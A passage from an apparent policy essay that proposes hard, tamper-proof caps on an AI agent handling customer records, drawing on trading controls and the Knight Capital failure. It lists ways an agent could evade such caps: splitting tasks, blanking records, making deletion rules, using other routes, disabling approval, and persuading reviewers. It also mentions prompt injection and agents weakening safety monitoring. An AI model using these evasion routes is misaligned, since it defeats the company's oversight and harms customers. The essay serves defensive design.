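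Records also don't stop errors by themselves. Knight's systems sent 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but these didn't stop it. meelod expects AI agents to make this problem worse by producing many plausible logs, summaries and explanations, some of them useless.

### A rule for an agent that manages customer records

Suppose a company with 80,000 customers has an agent that answers their e-mails, updates their records and deletes duplicates. The company caps it at 500 e-mails an hour and 50 deletions a task. A law on the pattern of the Market Access Rule might read:

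1. A company that lets an AI agent write to its customers or change their records must have controls reasonably designed to manage the risks, and must pass every such action through them.
2. The controls must reject any action that would exceed a preset limit on e-mails, deletions or other changes.
3. The company must set the limits and keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control. Neither the agent nor its developer may change them.
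4. When the agent reaches a limit, the controls must block all further actions of that kind until a designated employee has found the cause and recorded a reason for restarting.
5. The company must review and test the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with this rule.

The law would let the company choose the figures of 500 and 50 but require it to justify them. It could probably do so if the agent sent 300 e-mails in its busiest normal hour and made 30 deletions in its largest normal task. The company could buy the gateway from a vendor, but its own staff would control the settings. Those staff should not belong to the team that wants the agent to work faster.

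Paragraph 4 goes beyond the Market Access Rule, which requires a broker to reject an order but not to find out why the customer sent it. It is closer to the European limit on repeated executions. If a fault makes the agent send ten e-mails a second, it reaches the cap of 500 after 50 seconds. If the count restarted each hour, the agent could still send 12,000 unwanted e-mails in a day. The gateway should also count e-mails over the previous 60 minutes rather than by clock hour, or the agent could send 500 at 9:59 and another 500 at 10:00.

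The gateway should stop the agent without trying to repair the damage. Wang and Saxena tested a similar choice in a simulated stock market with many AI agents. When the controls sold an agent's shares after a 3 percent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 market shocks, because each wave of sales triggered the next. They recommend halting the agent instead. Outside trading, an automatic apology to everyone who received a faulty e-mail could also make things worse, especially if the same fault had corrupted the address list.

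The deletion cap has a different weakness, because it depends on what counts as a task. An agent with 3,000 duplicates to remove could split the work into 60 tasks of 50 deletions each, or hand parts of it to other agents that have their own allowances. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that, under Indian law, trading controls cover a firm's own algorithm, but no legal instrument covers the delegation of trading authority to an agent that calls on other agents. Just as child orders are checked against their parent, the gateway can count every helper's deletions toward the original task. It can also set a daily limit across all tasks.

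The company does have more time than a broker. A delay of a few milliseconds can cost a trader money, but few customers will notice if an e-mail waits ten minutes, and the company can keep deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. An employee who sees an alert then has a chance to stop the e-mail or restore the records. For many office tasks, a delay like this might be more useful than a tighter cap.

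The chief executive's signature is probably the weakest part of the rule. Knight's chief executive had signed the certificate, and its router still failed. *Type-Checked Compliance* describes the Market Access Rule as a response to disasters such as Knight's, but the SEC had adopted it 21 months before that failure. For the test in paragraph 5, staff should therefore actually try to send a 501st e-mail and delete a 51st record, and confirm that the gateway blocks both.

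### What gets past the caps

Suppose a customer asks for a copy of an invoice, and the agent attaches a spreadsheet with the details of all 80,000 customers. The gateway counts this as one e-mail toward the limit of 500.

The cause might be a mistake or an attack. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a message or document, and the agent follows it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) warns that a single injected instruction can lead an office agent to send mass e-mails, delete data or misuse passwords. The caps would limit the e-mails and deletions, but they wouldn't stop a single message that gave away a password.

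The company could add a check that blocks large attachments or long lists of names. But the check could also block a business customer's legitimate request for a long list of its own orders, and it could miss a short message whose few confidential lines do serious harm.

The agent could also produce the effect of a capped action with an uncapped tool. Instead of deleting a record, it could blank out the name and address. It could create a rule that removes inactive customers overnight, so that the database deletes them and the agent's deletion count stays at zero. Or it could send one e-mail to 80,000 recipients.

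The company can close some of these gaps by counting effects instead of commands, for example recipients instead of e-mails, and records changed in any way instead of deletions. It can also block every tool that has no limit, as FIA recommends for products with no size limit. This would cover plugins that someone connects after the company has set its limits. But the agent then can't use a new tool until someone has thought about how it might go wrong, and employees may find this annoying enough to ask for exceptions.

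### Faulty software and software with a goal

Knight's router was faulty, but it didn't change its orders to get around controls. If a hard block had rejected its orders, the router would presumably have kept sending the same kind of order, and the block would have kept rejecting them.

Suppose an employee tells the customer records agent to remove 3,000 duplicates by Friday, and the gateway refuses the 51st deletion. A capable agent may treat the refusal as an obstacle to get around. It could start a new task, blank out the records, write a program that reaches the database by another route, or e-mail a manager to ask for a higher limit. None of this requires a wish to do harm, and a resourceful employee with a deadline might try some of the same things.

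In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring. Knight's monitoring also failed, but only because its screen couldn't keep up with heavy trading. The router couldn't switch the monitoring off and had no goal that would have been easier to reach without it.

Trading offers some experience in controlling goal-directed behavior, because traders have goals too. Citigroup's traders made about 985 changes to a limit without the required approval. ESMA tells firms not to let a trader split a blocked order into smaller ones, and the SEC does not let customers control the limits on their own trading. These controls may be more useful for AI agents than the price collar, which mainly catches mistakes. But traders also know they could lose their jobs or go to prison, as David Miller did after the Apple trade. It is unclear what would deter an agent, which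 can also try many more workarounds in an hour than a person can.

The main reply is that a limit the agent can't tamper with doesn't depend on the agent's motives. A gateway with a limit of 500 e-mails blocks the 501st whether the agent is malfunctioning, has been deceived or is deliberately trying to exceed the limit. Wang and Saxena argue that limits on trading agents should be enforced outside the model because attackers can override a model's instructions.

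Their simulation gives the argument some support. They first showed three language models a fake headline about a company whose shares the models held, and the models sold their whole positions. They then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made the same decisions. With 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in every run. An automatic freeze on orders combined with hard loss limits prevented the crash. Neither control required a response from the model, which matters because one published trading design took more than four minutes to reach a decision.

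This is good evidence that outside limits can contain agents that someone has fooled. It is weaker evidence that they can contain agents that resist, because the simulated agents could not tamper with the controls or trade somewhere else.

The reply holds only if every route to the harmful result passes through the limit and the agent can't change the limit. Both conditions are hard to maintain in an ordinary office. One of the options systems in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* has a documented setting that turns off the human approval step, and an agent that can restart its own software may be able to choose that setting. Tomašev and colleagues describe a more basic tension, which they call the leakage problem. An agent is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but every channel it uses to do so is also a possible way out of its limits.

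The agent can also reach the people who control its limit. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its human reviewers. The customer records agent can write e-mail, so it can send a persuasive request to the employee who decides on restarts. Morgan Stanley's staff raised Rochdale's limit twice in one day, though nobody at Rochdale had asked them to. An employee who gets a request from the agent should check the gateway's own records before relying on the agent's explanation.

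Even a limit that nobody can change restricts only how many actions an agent takes, not which ones. A faulty program would probably use up its 500 e-mails on duplicates and nonsense, but an agent pursuing a goal can pick the one e-mail that helps it most. The same cap may therefore allow far more harm from a capable agent than from a broken one. Where a single action could be disastrous, the only safe cap is zero. The customer records agent, for example, can answer a question about one invoice without having access to the full customer list.
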